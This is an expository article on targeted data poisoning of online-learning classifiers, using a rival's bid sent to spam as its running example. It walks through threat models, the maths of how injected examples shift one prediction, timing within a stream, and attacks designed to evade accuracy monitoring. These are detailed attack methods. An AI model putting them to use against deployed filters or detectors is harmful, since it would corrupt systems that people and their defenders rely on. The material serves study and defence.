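# Targeted Data Poisoning of Online-Learning Classifiers: Making a Model Misclassify One Unmodified Input

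## The attack and the assumptions behind it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the data it learns from. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the system misclassify one particular item without changing that item. Suppose two firms are bidding for the same contract, and one wants to keep the customer from seeing the other's offer. It cannot open, alter or hold back the rival's email, but it can send the customer email of its own, and the customer's spam filter learns from incoming mail. So the firm sends junk messages full of the rival's company name, product names and employee names. The filter learns to treat these words as signs of spam, and when the real bid arrives, it goes to the spam folder, which the customer rarely opens. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described this case in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*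 and tried the attack on SpamBayes, a popular email filter.

The filter keeps learning after deployment, and the attacker wants it to misclassify a single message. Researchers have studied attacks on models that keep learning and attacks on single items at length, but seldom the two together. Many experiments target one item and train the model only once. Others attack a model that learns from a stream and measure the damage to its overall accuracy. A measurement from one kind of experiment does not apply to the other without further argument.

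### Classifiers that keep learning

A classifier is a function that takes an item, such as an email or an image, and returns a label, such as "spam" or "legitimate". The label depends on the classifier's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a linear classifier, the parameters are a list of weights $w$, one for each feature of the item $x$. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products, and returns one label if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. A training update is any step that changes the parameters in response to data.

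Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, work with a common update rule, online gradient descent. When the labelled example $(x_t, y_t)$ arrives at time $t$, the learner computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\left(\nabla \ell(w_t,(x_t,y_t)) + \nabla \Omega(w_t)\right)$$

The loss $\ell$ is large when the current weights fit the example badly. Its gradient $\nabla \ell$ points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so subtracting it from the weights makes them fit the new example a little better. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps the weights small, and the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the step size and typically shrinks over time. Each new set of weights starts from the previous one, so whoever supplies $(x_t, y_t)$ has some influence on every later model.

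An online learner, in the broad sense, is a model that updates repeatedly on new data. Per-example updating changes the parameters whenever an example arrives, as in the formula, and can then discard the example. A sliding window keeps the latest examples, say 10,000, and refits the model to them. Periodic retraining collects data for a while, then fits a new model to some or all of the accumulated data. Nelson and colleagues assume that an organisation retrains its spam filter about once a week because both spam and ordinary mail change. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that the signals from an industrial plant also drift as it operates, so operators often retrain their attack detectors on new readings, which gives an attacker who can imitate those readings a chance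 to influence the next detector.

The update schedule determines how long an injected example (one that the attacker crafts and adds to the stream) affects the model. If the model trains on a window of the most recent 10,000 examples, the injected example counts fully until 10,000 newer ones have arrived, then not at all. A filter that retrains on its whole archive never loses the example, but the example's share of the data shrinks as legitimate mail accumulates. With per-example updating, the example changes the weights once, and later examples may or may not reverse that change. Under periodic retraining, it has no effect until the next retraining.

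### Evasion, backdoors and indiscriminate poisoning

A spammer who wants to get past a filter will usually rewrite the spam. This is called evasion, where the attacker alters the input until the unchanged model gets it wrong. The bidding firm cannot do this because the message belongs to somebody else. Even an attacker who owns the item may be unable to use evasion. Bhargava and Clifton, in *Poisoning Attacks Against SVM based Anomaly Detection Techniques*, consider someone who wants to hide from an anomaly detector, a model that flags data unlike what it has learned to treat as normal. This person cannot change their own data without defeating their purpose, but they can create fake data points for the detector to learn from.

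In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some training examples so that the model learns to associate it with a label of the attacker's choosing. The trigger might be a small patch in the corner of an image. Later the attacker adds the same trigger to whatever input the model is supposed to misclassify. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. To use one against the bid, the firm would have to persuade its rival to include the trigger. Usage varies, and Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, count backdoors as a sophisticated kind of targeted poisoning and call their own attack "trigger-less" to mark the difference.

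Like the attack on the bid, indiscriminate poisoning corrupts the training data, but it aims to cause as many errors as possible, regardless of which inputs the model misclassifies. A spammer could profit from this, since users will soon switch off a filter that throws out half of their legitimate mail. The bidding firm would gain little, because if the customer disables the filter, the rival's bid gets through with everything else.

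This leaves instance-targeted poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training data to change the prediction on one particular item. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) specify in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* that the adversary knows the target item but the learning algorithm does not. This matters a good deal because a defender who knew which email was targeted could simply read it. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues, who later developed it into the taxonomy that most of this literature still cites.

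### The taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) sorts attacks along three axes: influence, security violation and specificity. Influence is causative if the attacker has some control over the training data, and exploratory if the attacker only probes and exploits a model someone else trained. The security violation concerns integrity if the system lets something harmful through, and availability if it blocks something harmless. Specificity is targeted if the attacker aims at a particular item, and indiscriminate if any error from a broad class will do. The axes are independent, which gives at least eight classes of attack, although each axis is a spectrum. This is especially true of specificity, since an attacker may care about one email or about all emails that follow a certain template.

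Instance-targeted poisoning is causative and targeted by definition, and it has an integrity version and an availability version.

Barreno and colleagues call the integrity version "the spam foretold". An attacker who plans to send a spam message next month first sends harmless messages made of the same words, so that the filter learns to associate those words with legitimate mail. Their toy example is the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", which the attacker recasts as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same nine distinct words, so a filter that records only which words occur treats them as identical. The attack would be harder for a pitch with words that are already strong evidence of spam, such as "Viagra", and it fails if the filter does not retrain before the campaign begins. Gupta and colleagues give an example of the same class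 outside email, in which a loan applicant poisons the lender's training data so that the resulting model approves the loan.

The blocked bid is an example of the availability version, "the rogue filter". Here the harmful messages are the training data, and the targeted item is innocent. In the taxonomy this is a causative, targeted, availability attack, and Nelson and colleagues classify it the same way. Barreno and colleagues mention an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security system to block a competing web store's customers as intruders.

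The terms have since changed meaning. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "availability" for attacks that disrupt the service as a whole, and classify all targeted poisoning as "integrity" attacks because the model then produces the output the attacker wants. In their usage, the blocked bid is an integrity violation. The older usage is more informative about a single item because it indicates the direction of the error.

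Barreno and colleagues also describe the causative attack as a game. The defender picks a learning procedure, the attacker picks a way of influencing the training data, and the trained model's errors determine each side's loss. In a targeted attack, nearly all the loss comes from errors on a few items. Their account mostly covers a single round, but they allow for an iterated game in which both sides remember everything from earlier rounds. The owner of an online learner is in this iterated game.

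### What the attacker can do and know

Whether an attack is feasible depends on several separate assumptions, and published attacks differ on each of them.

1. The attacker can add examples to the training data and can do nothing else to it. This append-only attacker is a fair picture of many real ones. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that an attacker usually cannot reach an existing training database but may well supply new data, for example to the repositories and decoy machines that collect malware samples for training. Even the additions have limits: Nelson and colleagues let the attacker write the body of an email but not its header. Other papers grant more. Gao and colleagues define separate classes of adversary who add, remove, relabel or replace up to $b$ examples. Wang and Chaudhuri let theirs rewrite up to $K$ examples anywhere in the stream, and in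 Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, the attacker may perturb each item as it arrives. These powers are not interchangeable. Imagine a classifier that labels an item by majority vote among nine identical training examples, all marked "legitimate". An attacker who can relabel needs to change five of them. One who can only add needs ten new ones.

2. Someone other than the attacker assigns the labels. In the spam case the injected emails go into training as spam, and rightly, because they are spam. Nelson and colleagues treat this as a restriction on the attacker, and remark that injected emails with the label "legitimate" could enable stronger attacks that put spam in the inbox. The same holds where analysts label by hand, or where antivirus signatures label the files that people upload to a threat-intelligence service. An attack that works under this restriction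 is clean-label poisoning: every injected example carries the label that an honest annotator would give it. If the attacker does choose the labels, the problem becomes much easier, and Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers mostly study targeted poisoning in the clean-label setting for that reason. Gupta and colleagues go the other way and study an attacker who can change labels and nothing else, on the ground that label errors are common and easy to introduce.

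3. The attacker knows something about the model and its data. A white-box attacker knows everything: the training data, the type of model, the settings of the training algorithm. A black-box attacker knows next to nothing and can at most submit queries and see the answers. Gray-box covers the range between. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often part of the training set, and defend this as the usual caution in security research, where it is better to overrate an opponent than to underrate one. With a stream there is the further matter of the future. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knows the entire stream in advance, including its order, which no one attacking a live system could know. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption, and their attacker knows neither the future items nor the distribution that generates them.

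4. The attacker knows something about the target item. At one extreme the firm has a copy of the bid. More realistically it can guess a part of the wording, and its guesses will be better if bids follow a common template. For images, Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?*, object that most earlier work gives the attacker the exact target picture. Someone who wants a car to misread a certain stop sign does not know from what distance or angle the camera will see it, or against what background.

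5. The attacker has a budget, i.e. a limit on how many training examples, or what share of them, the attacker controls. In Chen and colleagues' set-up it is usually below 1% of the training set. For an online learner a percentage means little until one knows the period over which it runs. Take a customer who receives 1,000 emails a week, 50 of them from the attacker in one particular week. They make up 5% of the data if the filter trains on that week alone, and about 0.1% if it trains on a full year of mail.

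6. The target item arrives at a time that the attacker may or may not know. The injected examples have to reach the model first, and their effect must not have worn off by then. A tender has a closing date, so the bidding firm can plan its messages around it. An attacker without such a date has to keep the model wrong over a whole interval, which presumably costs more.

Researchers have studied settings that combine these assumptions in different ways. In the table, fine-tuning means further training an already trained network on new data. The last row covers test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model updates itself on the inputs people ask it to classify. No one labels those inputs, so an attacker has no labels to falsify. But Vassilev and colleagues list related attacks on semi-supervised learners, which train on a few labelled and many unlabelled examples. In these attacks, the attacker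 changes the prediction on a chosen item by corrupting only a small part of the unlabelled data.

| Setting | What the attacker controls | What the attacker cannot change | How the model updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | The text of emails sent to the victim | Headers, the label "spam", the legitimate email under attack | Retraining every week or so |
| Anomaly detector | New data points that the detector accepts as normal | Earlier data from other people, the intrusion to be hidden | Revising its estimate of "normal" as points arrive |
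| Fine-tuned neural network | Small alterations to some training images | The labels, the target image | One training run in most studies |
| Model adapting to unlabelled inputs | Some of the inputs awaiting classification | Other people's inputs, the target input | An update as inputs arrive |

### The goal in symbols

Write $S$ for the honest stream of examples up to time $T$, $x^*$ for the target item and $y^*$ for its correct label. The attacker picks a set $A$ of injected examples and, as far as the setting allows, the place of each one in the stream. Let $f_T^{S+A}$ be the classifier that the learner has arrived at by time $T$ after processing the honest and the injected examples in order. With a budget of $k$ examples, the attacker looks for a set $A$ such that

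$$|A| \le k \quad \text{and} \quad f_T^{S+A}(x^*) \neq y^*$$

A stricter version asks for a particular wrong label. With only two labels, as in spam filtering, the two versions coincide.

This has the same form as Wang and Chaudhuri's problem, in which the attacker alters at most $K$ examples to maximise some objective $f(w_T)$ on the final weights. They explain and test their attacks with $f$ as the error rate over all data, so their results cover online learning but not single targets. However, $f$ could also be the loss on $x^*$ alone. For one-off training, Chen and colleagues state the targeted problem as two nested optimisations. The inner one trains the model to the lowest average loss on the poisoned data, and the outer one searches for the poison that makes this trained model give the target the attacker's label.

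Wang and Chaudhuri explain why the nested formulation does not carry over directly to a stream. A model trained once to the lowest loss depends on which examples are in the dataset, but an online learner's weights also depend on their order, and changing the example at time $t$ affects all later weights. The same $k$ injected examples may therefore succeed at one point in the stream and fail at another.

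The formula also fixes a single moment $T$. Wang and Chaudhuri call an attack semi-online if only the final model counts, and fully online if the attacker's objective is summed over all the models along the way, $\sum_t f(w_t)$. For a single target, the fully online objective would measure how often the model misclassifies $x^*$. The semi-online objective fits a bid with a known date. A later paper, *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), uses both terms but adds assumptions to them. Its fully online attacker also knows the stream only up to the present and can add examples only at positions fixed beforehand. Results under the same term in the two papers therefore assume different attackers.

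One can instead ask for the smallest $k$ that suffices. Gupta and colleagues do this for an attacker who flips labels. They define a dataset's robustness, with respect to one test point, as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the altered labels and gives the test point the attacker's chosen label. For one handwritten "0" in a standard collection, two flips among thousands of training examples were enough for such a classifier to label it "4". They also prove that deciding whether this number lies below a given threshold is NP-complete, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist, and in practice they compute upper and lower bounds. A certificate supplies this kind of lower bound on the attacker's budget by proving that a prediction cannot change unless the attacker corrupts more than a stated number of examples. Gupta and colleagues assume one round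 of training throughout.

Many learners start from random parameters or shuffle their data, so the same poisoned stream can yield a model that misclassifies the target on one run but not on the next. Gao and colleagues distinguish an adversary who can tailor the poison to the learner's random choices from a weaker one who must fix the poison before the learner makes them. The weaker adversary succeeds with some probability, which an experimenter has to estimate by repeating the training.

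### Two measurements of success

The condition $f_T^{S+A}(x^*) \neq y^*$ applies only to the target, so a model that labels every email as spam satisfies it for any legitimate email. That would be indiscriminate poisoning, and the owner would probably notice, since ordinary performance metrics usually reveal an attack that degrades the whole model, as Vassilev and colleagues say. Chen and colleagues therefore require the attacker to change the target's label without compromising overall accuracy, and Gupta and colleagues define a targeted attack as one that affects the overall loss as little as possible. An experiment should report both the attack's success on the target and the model's overall accuracy, and compare them with those of a model trained on the same stream without the injected examples. Otherwise, an item that the model would have misclassified anyway counts as a success for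 the attacker.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a targeted attack. If a test set holds 10,000 items and the attack flips exactly one, accuracy falls by a hundredth of a percentage point, far less than it might vary from one week's mail to the next. Nor does high accuracy imply that single predictions are hard to change. Gao and colleagues poisoned four kinds of model, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to convolutional neural networks, and observed that the methods with high standard accuracy might be more vulnerable. They suggest that a complex model comes close to memorising its training data, which makes it easier to confuse at one chosen point. Their explanation is tentative, and the models were trained once on fixed data rather than online, but the finding is still a reason not to be reassured by a good test score.

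In *Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams*, Burkard and Lagesse (2017) studied a targeted attack on a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, as it learned from a data stream. They examined how the attack affected the metrics normally used to judge such a model, and proposed a new metric to detect the attack while it was under way. Few other studies combine an online learner with a targeted attack. When Wang and Chaudhuri surveyed the field a year later, the closest work they could cite was a single paper in which the attacker poisons a stream so that the final classifier misclassifies one pre-specified input.

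## How injected examples change one prediction over a stream of updates

An injected example can affect the target's prediction only by changing the model's weights. The learner adjusts the weights to fit the new example better, and because the classifier uses the same weights for every item, the target's score changes too. For a linear classifier, the size of this change is simple to calculate.

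### The effect of a single update

Let the label be $+1$ for "legitimate" and $-1$ for "spam", and call $w \cdot x$ the score of item $x$. The classifier returns the sign of the score. The logistic loss on an injected example $z$ with label $y$ is $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot z})$, which is close to zero if the score is large and has the right sign, and grows as the score moves the wrong way. Ignoring the penalty on large weights, one gradient step gives

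$$w' = w + \eta\,\sigma(-y\,w\cdot z)\,y\,z, \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Zhang and colleagues use the same update for their online logistic regression. Multiplying both sides by the target item $x^*$ gives the change in its score:

$$w'\cdot x^* - w\cdot x^* = \eta \;\sigma(-y\,w\cdot z)\; y\; (z\cdot x^*)$$

The learner's owner sets the learning rate $\eta$, which scales the whole step. The sigmoid term $\sigma(-y\,w\cdot z)$ is the probability that the model gave to the wrong label for $z$ before the update. If an email is labeled spam and the filter already gave it a 99% probability of being spam, this term is 0.01 and the update barely changes the filter. The label $y$ determines the direction of the step. When the last factor is positive, a spam label lowers the target's score and a legitimate label raises it.

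That last factor, the inner product $z\cdot x^*$, measures how much the injected example and the target have in common. If each feature records whether a certain word occurs, it is the number of words the two emails share. An injected email that shares no words with the target does not change the target's score. The sigmoid never exceeds 1 and the label only supplies a sign, so the attacker changes the score mainly by making the injected example similar to the target. The attacker could also multiply all of $z$'s features by 100, but a learner can easily rule this out. Wang and Chaudhuri assume a learner that forces every feature into the range from $-1$ to $1$.

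The formula also holds for any other item $x$ in place of $x^*$, so it gives the side effects on other items' scores. An example that overlaps with the target and little else changes the target's score but leaves most others unchanged, which is the goal of a targeted attack. This is why the rival's company name is more useful to the bidding firm than common business vocabulary.

The calculation is only approximate for a neural network, because the score is not a fixed weighted sum. To first order in the learning rate $\eta$, an update on $z$ changes the target's loss by $-\eta$ times the inner product of the loss gradients on the target and on $z$. The attacker wants the inner product to be negative, so that fitting $z$ increases the target's loss. Gradient matching, a common way of crafting poison for neural networks, builds on the same relation.

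### Ten injected examples and some honest ones

Suppose the weights are $w=(0.5,\,0.3)$ and the target is $x^*=(1,\,1)$, a legitimate item with a score of 0.8. The attacker injects $z=(1,\,0.5)$ with label $-1$, and the learning rate is 0.1. The score of $z$ is 0.65, so the sigmoid term is about 0.657. The overlap $z\cdot x^*$ is 1.5. The first update therefore lowers the target's score by $0.1\times 0.657\times 1.5$, or about 0.099. Repeating the same injection gives:

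| Injected examples so far | Target's score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.701 |
| 2 | 0.606 |
| 5 | 0.335 |
| 9 | 0.011 |
| 10 | −0.063 |

The tenth injection makes the score negative, so the classifier now mislabels the target. The steps have shrunk from 0.099 to 0.075 because the model assigns a higher probability to $z$ being spam after each injection.

Legitimate examples can counteract the injected ones. Suppose a legitimate example $c=(0.5,\,1)$ with label $+1$ arrives right after the tenth injection. Its overlap with the target is also 1.5, and it raises the target's score by 0.076, to 0.013, which is enough to undo the attack. If a copy of $c$ follows each injection from the beginning, the score after ten of each is still 0.47. At first, the legitimate examples change the score less than the injected ones do, because the model already classifies $c$ correctly and learns less from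 it. As the target's score falls, the effect of the legitimate examples grows and that of the injected ones shrinks.

The order of the same twenty examples makes a considerable difference:

| Order of the examples | Target's final score |
|---|---|
| Ten injected, then ten honest | 0.60 |
| Alternating, starting with an injected one | 0.47 |
| Ten honest, then ten injected | 0.32 |

In this example, the injected examples have the most effect when they come last, but none of the three orders flips the label. With this much honest traffic, an attacker would need more than ten examples, or examples with a larger overlap.

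### How an early injection fades

To see what is left of an injection at time $T$, one can follow a small change in the weights through the later updates. Wang and Chaudhuri do this with the chain rule. For logistic loss with the penalty $\frac{c}{2}\|w\|^2$, where $c$ is now a constant, the update on a later example $(x_s, y_s)$ multiplies any earlier change by the matrix

$$(1-\eta_s c)\,I \;-\; \eta_s\,p_s(1-p_s)\,x_s x_s^{\top}$$

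where $p_s$ is the probability that the model gives to the label $y_s$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. The first term shrinks the change by the same factor in every direction. With a learning rate of 0.1 and $c=0.1$, the factor is 0.99 per update, so half of the change has gone after 69 updates. The second term removes some of what remains, but only in the direction of the example that has just arrived, and it removes most when the model is unsure about that example.

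A change therefore lasts longest in directions that rarely appear in later data. For an email filter, this suggests that poisoning tied to a rare word, such as the name of a small firm, would last longer than poisoning tied to "invoice" or "meeting", which appear in legitimate mail every day. This is an inference from the formula, and none of these experiments measured it for an individual target.

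The learning rate also affects when injected examples have the most influence. If it stays constant, recent examples have the most. If it falls in proportion to $1/t$, the learning rate for the first example in a stream of 400 is 400 times the rate for the last, and the early examples largely determine the final model. An attacker who starts injecting examples late then has little influence, however well they choose them.

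### Choosing positions in a known stream

Wang and Chaudhuri formulate the attack as an optimisation problem. Their attacker knows the whole stream and may rewrite up to $K$ of its examples, but every rewritten example must stay within the range the learner accepts. The attacker maximises $f(w_T)$ in the semi-online setting and $\sum_t f(w_t)$ in the fully online one.

Their objective $f$ is the overall error rate, which gradient methods cannot optimise directly because it jumps whenever an item's predicted label changes. They replace it with the logistic loss on held-out data, but maximising this loss can get stuck at a classifier that gives every item the same label. So they reverse the held-out labels and have the attacker fit the reversed set as well as possible. They then use the chain rule to calculate how the result depends on each example in the stream.

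It remains to decide which examples to change. There are more than $10^{55}$ ways of picking 40 positions out of 400, so Wang and Chaudhuri propose three shortcuts:

- The Incremental attack repeatedly finds the example whose alteration would help most at that moment and moves it a small step, until it has changed $K$ different examples.
- The Interval attack alters $K$ consecutive examples, and tries different starting points to find the best block.
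- The Teach-and-Reinforce attack spends part of the budget on the beginning of the stream, to teach the model the wrong rule, and spreads the rest evenly over what follows so that the model does not unlearn it.

Wang and Chaudhuri tested the attacks on images of two handwritten digits, images of two kinds of footwear, a spam dataset and synthetic data, with streams of 400 examples and an initial classifier trained on separate clean data. Incremental and Interval were the most effective overall when only the final model counted, and Teach-and-Reinforce was when every model along the way counted. The best online attack beat both an attacker who ignored the order of the data and one who only flipped labels, though the effect was small on the synthetic data. In the semi-online setting, Incremental and Interval mostly altered the end of the stream if the learning rate was constant or fell slowly,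 and the beginning if it fell quickly. The attacks harmed learners with a quickly falling rate most, and Wang and Chaudhuri suspect this is because those learners' final classifier depends too heavily on a few early examples.

These results concern overall error. For a single target, the calculation is simpler because the reversed held-out set shrinks to one item, $x^*$ with the wrong label, but the attacker needs an extra term in the objective to keep the other predictions intact. The findings on timing should still broadly apply, because they depend on the update rule, not the choice of $f$. For instance, if the filter has a constant learning rate, the bidding firm's emails would have the most effect shortly before the tender closes. The accuracy figures do not apply to a single target, because they measure the average damage from a given budget, and one item's prediction may be much easier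 or harder to change than the average.

### Attackers who cannot see the future

Zhang and colleagues, whose attacker does not know the rest of the stream, treat the attack as a problem of optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time at the lowest cost. The system is the learner. At each step, the attacker sees the current model and the incoming example, decides how to alter the example, and pays a cost

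$$g = \lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model, $z_t$ the honest example and $a_t$ the altered one. The first term measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, the second measures how large the alteration is, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The attacker minimises the discounted sum of all future costs.

The attacker estimates the distribution of future examples from those it has seen. It samples a possible sequence of future examples from this estimate, plans a sequence of alterations and carries out only the first. When the next example arrives, it plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Zhang and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss from planning with an estimate instead of the true distribution is at most proportional to the estimate's error. For data drawn from a finite set, this bound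 shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observed examples.

In a small test, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters, which clean data would have moved to $-1$ and $+1$. The attacker wanted them at $-3$ and $+3$. Over 500 steps, the total cost was 3,643 without an attack and 1,265 with planning. Knowing the entire future lowered it only slightly further, to 1,256. A greedy attacker, who minimised the cost of the current step alone, reached 3,372. The planner made large alterations early on, which raised its cost at first, and later needed only small ones to hold the centres in place. On ten real datasets, planning matched the attacker who knew the future in the seven cases where it could look 80 steps ahead.

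The attacker in these tests tried to steer the learner toward a chosen model. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) calls such attacks model-targeted and distinguishes them from instance-targeted ones. Zhang and colleagues also allow an attack objective based on the loss on one special example, but they did not test it. Reaching a chosen model that misclassifies $x^*$ is a stricter goal than causing that one error, because many other models also misclassify $x^*$. Any attack that gets close enough to the chosen model also succeeds on $x^*$, so the smallest budget that causes the error is no larger than the smallest budget that reaches the model, and is probably a good deal smaller. Burkard and Lagesse attacked a single input in a stream, but Zhang and colleagues count that attack among those that assume knowledge of all future data.

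Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, prove a theorem about an attacker who has a single target and cannot see future examples. The attacker gains control of each arriving example with probability $p$, independently of the others, and may replace it with any other correctly labelled example. At each opportunity, the attacker favours replacements that worsen the final model's performance on the target, averaged over possible futures. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, traces this line of work back to models of random data corruption from 1985.

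Suppose that, without an attack, the learner would misclassify the target with probability $\mu$ over the random draw of its training data. For this case, the bound that Mahloujifar and colleagues prove simplifies: apart from a small approximation error, the attacker can raise the probability to at least

$$\frac{\mu}{1-p+p\mu}$$

With $\mu=0.1$, the bound is about 0.18 if the attacker controls half the examples and 0.11 if they control a tenth. These are modest increases over $\mu$, but the attack works against any learning algorithm, and an attack on a particular algorithm may well exceed the bound. If the learner never gets the target wrong on honest data, then $\mu=0$ and the theorem guarantees the attacker no success.

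Mahloujifar and colleagues also study overall error under the same attack. If some classifier available to the learner fits all the honest data, the learner can still reach low overall error for any constant $p$ below 1, given enough examples. The attacker can therefore raise the risk for one item without preventing the learner from learning the task in general. The researchers evaluate the model once, at the end of the stream, and their attacker replaces examples, which an append-only attacker cannot do.

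### Label attacks and the share of honest data

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, study where a model settles if the attack never stops. A "teacher" model labels the data, a "student" learns from them online, and an attacker shifts each label part of the way towards the label a chosen target model would give. The attacker's objective penalises large shifts with weight $C$, so a low $C$ means a strong attack.

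For a linear student with squared loss and very large batches, they solve the problem exactly. The student's weights settle between the teacher's weights $w^t$ and the target model's weights $w^m$:

$$w = (1-d)\,w^t + d\,w^m, \qquad d = \frac{1}{1+C}$$

In the main case, the target model gives the opposite of every correct label, so $w^m=-w^t$. If $d$ is slightly below one half, the student's weights are a tiny positive multiple of the teacher's and every prediction is right, but if $d$ is slightly above one half, every prediction is wrong. Accuracy therefore drops from 100% to zero as $C$ falls below 1. Accuracy also collapsed once the attack passed a critical strength in experiments on digits and on photographs of cats and dogs, with models from logistic regression to deep networks.

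The objective is again a chosen model, but the formula also gives a condition for flipping one item. If the teacher gives $x^*$ the score $s^t$ and the target model gives it $s^m$, the student's score settles at $(1-d)s^t + d\,s^m$. With $s^t=0.8$ and $s^m=-2.4$, the label flips once $d$ exceeds 0.25, which requires $C$ below 3. With $s^m=-0.2$, it flips only if $d$ exceeds 0.8, which requires $C$ below 0.25. Each item therefore has its own threshold, and a target can flip long before overall accuracy collapses if the attacker picks a model that gives that target a strongly wrong score. Such a model may lie further from the teacher, in which case the same $d$ would require larger changes to the labels.

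Two of their other results are relevant to an attacker who controls only part of the stream. With $C=1$, a greedy attack moves a student that learns from single examples three quarters of the way to the target model ($d=0.75$), but moves one that learns in batches of ten only to $d=0.55$. The attacker applies one shift to the whole batch, which fits each example less well than a shift chosen for that example. If the attacker can choose a separate shift for each example, large batches no longer protect the student. Honest data weaken the attack more. When the attacker can alter only a fraction $\rho$ of each large batch, the effective cost of attacking rises from $C$ to $C/\rho$. At $C=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, $d$ drops from 0.5 to about 0.09. This attacker does not know how many honest examples the student receives and so does not compensate for them. An attacker who did know might do better.

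Margiotta and colleagues find that greedy attacks work nearly as well as attacks with full knowledge of the future, whereas the greedy attack tested by Zhang and colleagues did badly. The results seem to differ because the attackers have different objectives. Zhang and colleagues' attacker considers only the current step. Margiotta and colleagues' attacker also considers the model after the next update, and gives it a weight roughly equal to the number of updates over which the learner forgets, which is 50 in their linear simulations. An attacker who knows how quickly the learner forgets apparently doesn't need an elaborate plan.

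### Preparing the model for a later step

In all of these attacks, the harm builds up gradually. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack designed to cause the harm in a single step, before anyone monitoring the model's accuracy can intervene. The attack builds on the product of gradients described above. An ordinary attacker changes only the latest batch of data, while this one uses many earlier updates to change the model itself, so that a particular later batch, the trigger batch, does unusual damage. During this accumulative phase, the attacker also tries to keep accuracy within a normal range. The trigger batch is training data and may contain no poisoned examples, so it is not a backdoor trigger.

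They simulated online learning with ResNet-18, an image classifier of moderate size, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Without the accumulative phase, a clean batch raised accuracy from 83.4% to 84.1%. After it, a clean trigger batch lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 76.9%. A poisoned batch with the largest alterations they tried lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on its own, and by 11.0 points after an accumulative phase in which the attacker kept refining the batch. A drop of 12.0 points required changing the momentum setting of the learner's optimiser, which an attacker who can only supply data cannot do.

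The paper's most striking figure, a fall from 82.1% to 27.7% in one step, comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute updates and send them to a server. The attacker there alters the updates directly, which is a much greater power than adding images to a stream. Even in the online experiments, the attacker could see the model's current parameters and knew the trigger batch in advance. In the default setting, it altered every image in each batch of the accumulative phase. When it could alter only a tenth of the images, the drop in one comparison shrank from 12.0 to 6.2 points.

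*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) attributes the attack's secrecy to spreading the poison over many states of the model, so that no single change has to be conspicuous. Both papers study attacks on overall accuracy. To target one input, an attacker could replace the validation data with $x^*$ in the product of gradients and keep the condition on overall accuracy. Accuracy should then not fall even at the last step, so monitoring it would not reveal the attack. Pang and colleagues did not try this, so its effectiveness is unknown.

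Preparation could hardly work on a linear classifier, because it can change only the sigmoid term in the trigger example's effect on the target's score, $\eta\,\sigma(-y\,w\cdot z)\,y\,(z\cdot x^*)$. In the worked example, this term starts at 0.657 and cannot exceed 1, so preparation could increase the first step from 0.099 to at most 0.15. In a neural network, the score's gradient also depends on the weights, so the attacker has much more to prepare.

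### Poisoning a long sequence of tasks

In continual learning, an online learner receives its data in large blocks, or tasks, and cannot go back to earlier ones. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask whether such a model can still converge to the right answer if an attacker alters the data of some tasks. After each task, their learner minimises the loss on the new data plus a penalty for moving away from its previous weights, and the defender chooses the penalty.

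An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks, $K$, grows in proportion to the total number of tasks, $T$, and infrequent if $K$ stays below a fixed limit however long the stream runs. It is bounded if the budget for each poisoned task grows more slowly than $T$, and unbounded otherwise. It is shifted if the alterations have a consistent direction, and non-shifted if they average to zero.

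Hu and Duan prove that, with this kind of learner, no choice of penalty guarantees convergence for some problems under frequent, shifted attacks, because the defender cannot tell a persistent push by the attacker from a real change in the data. The same holds for frequent attacks that are unbounded but non-shifted. Infrequent attacks are manageable even if they are unbounded. For linear regression in which the attacker changes only labels, Hu and Duan combine a suitable penalty with a check that compares consecutive updates and discards suspicious tasks. The remaining error is then of order $K^2/T$, so doubling the number of poisoned tasks $K$ requires a stream length $T$ four times as long for the same accuracy.

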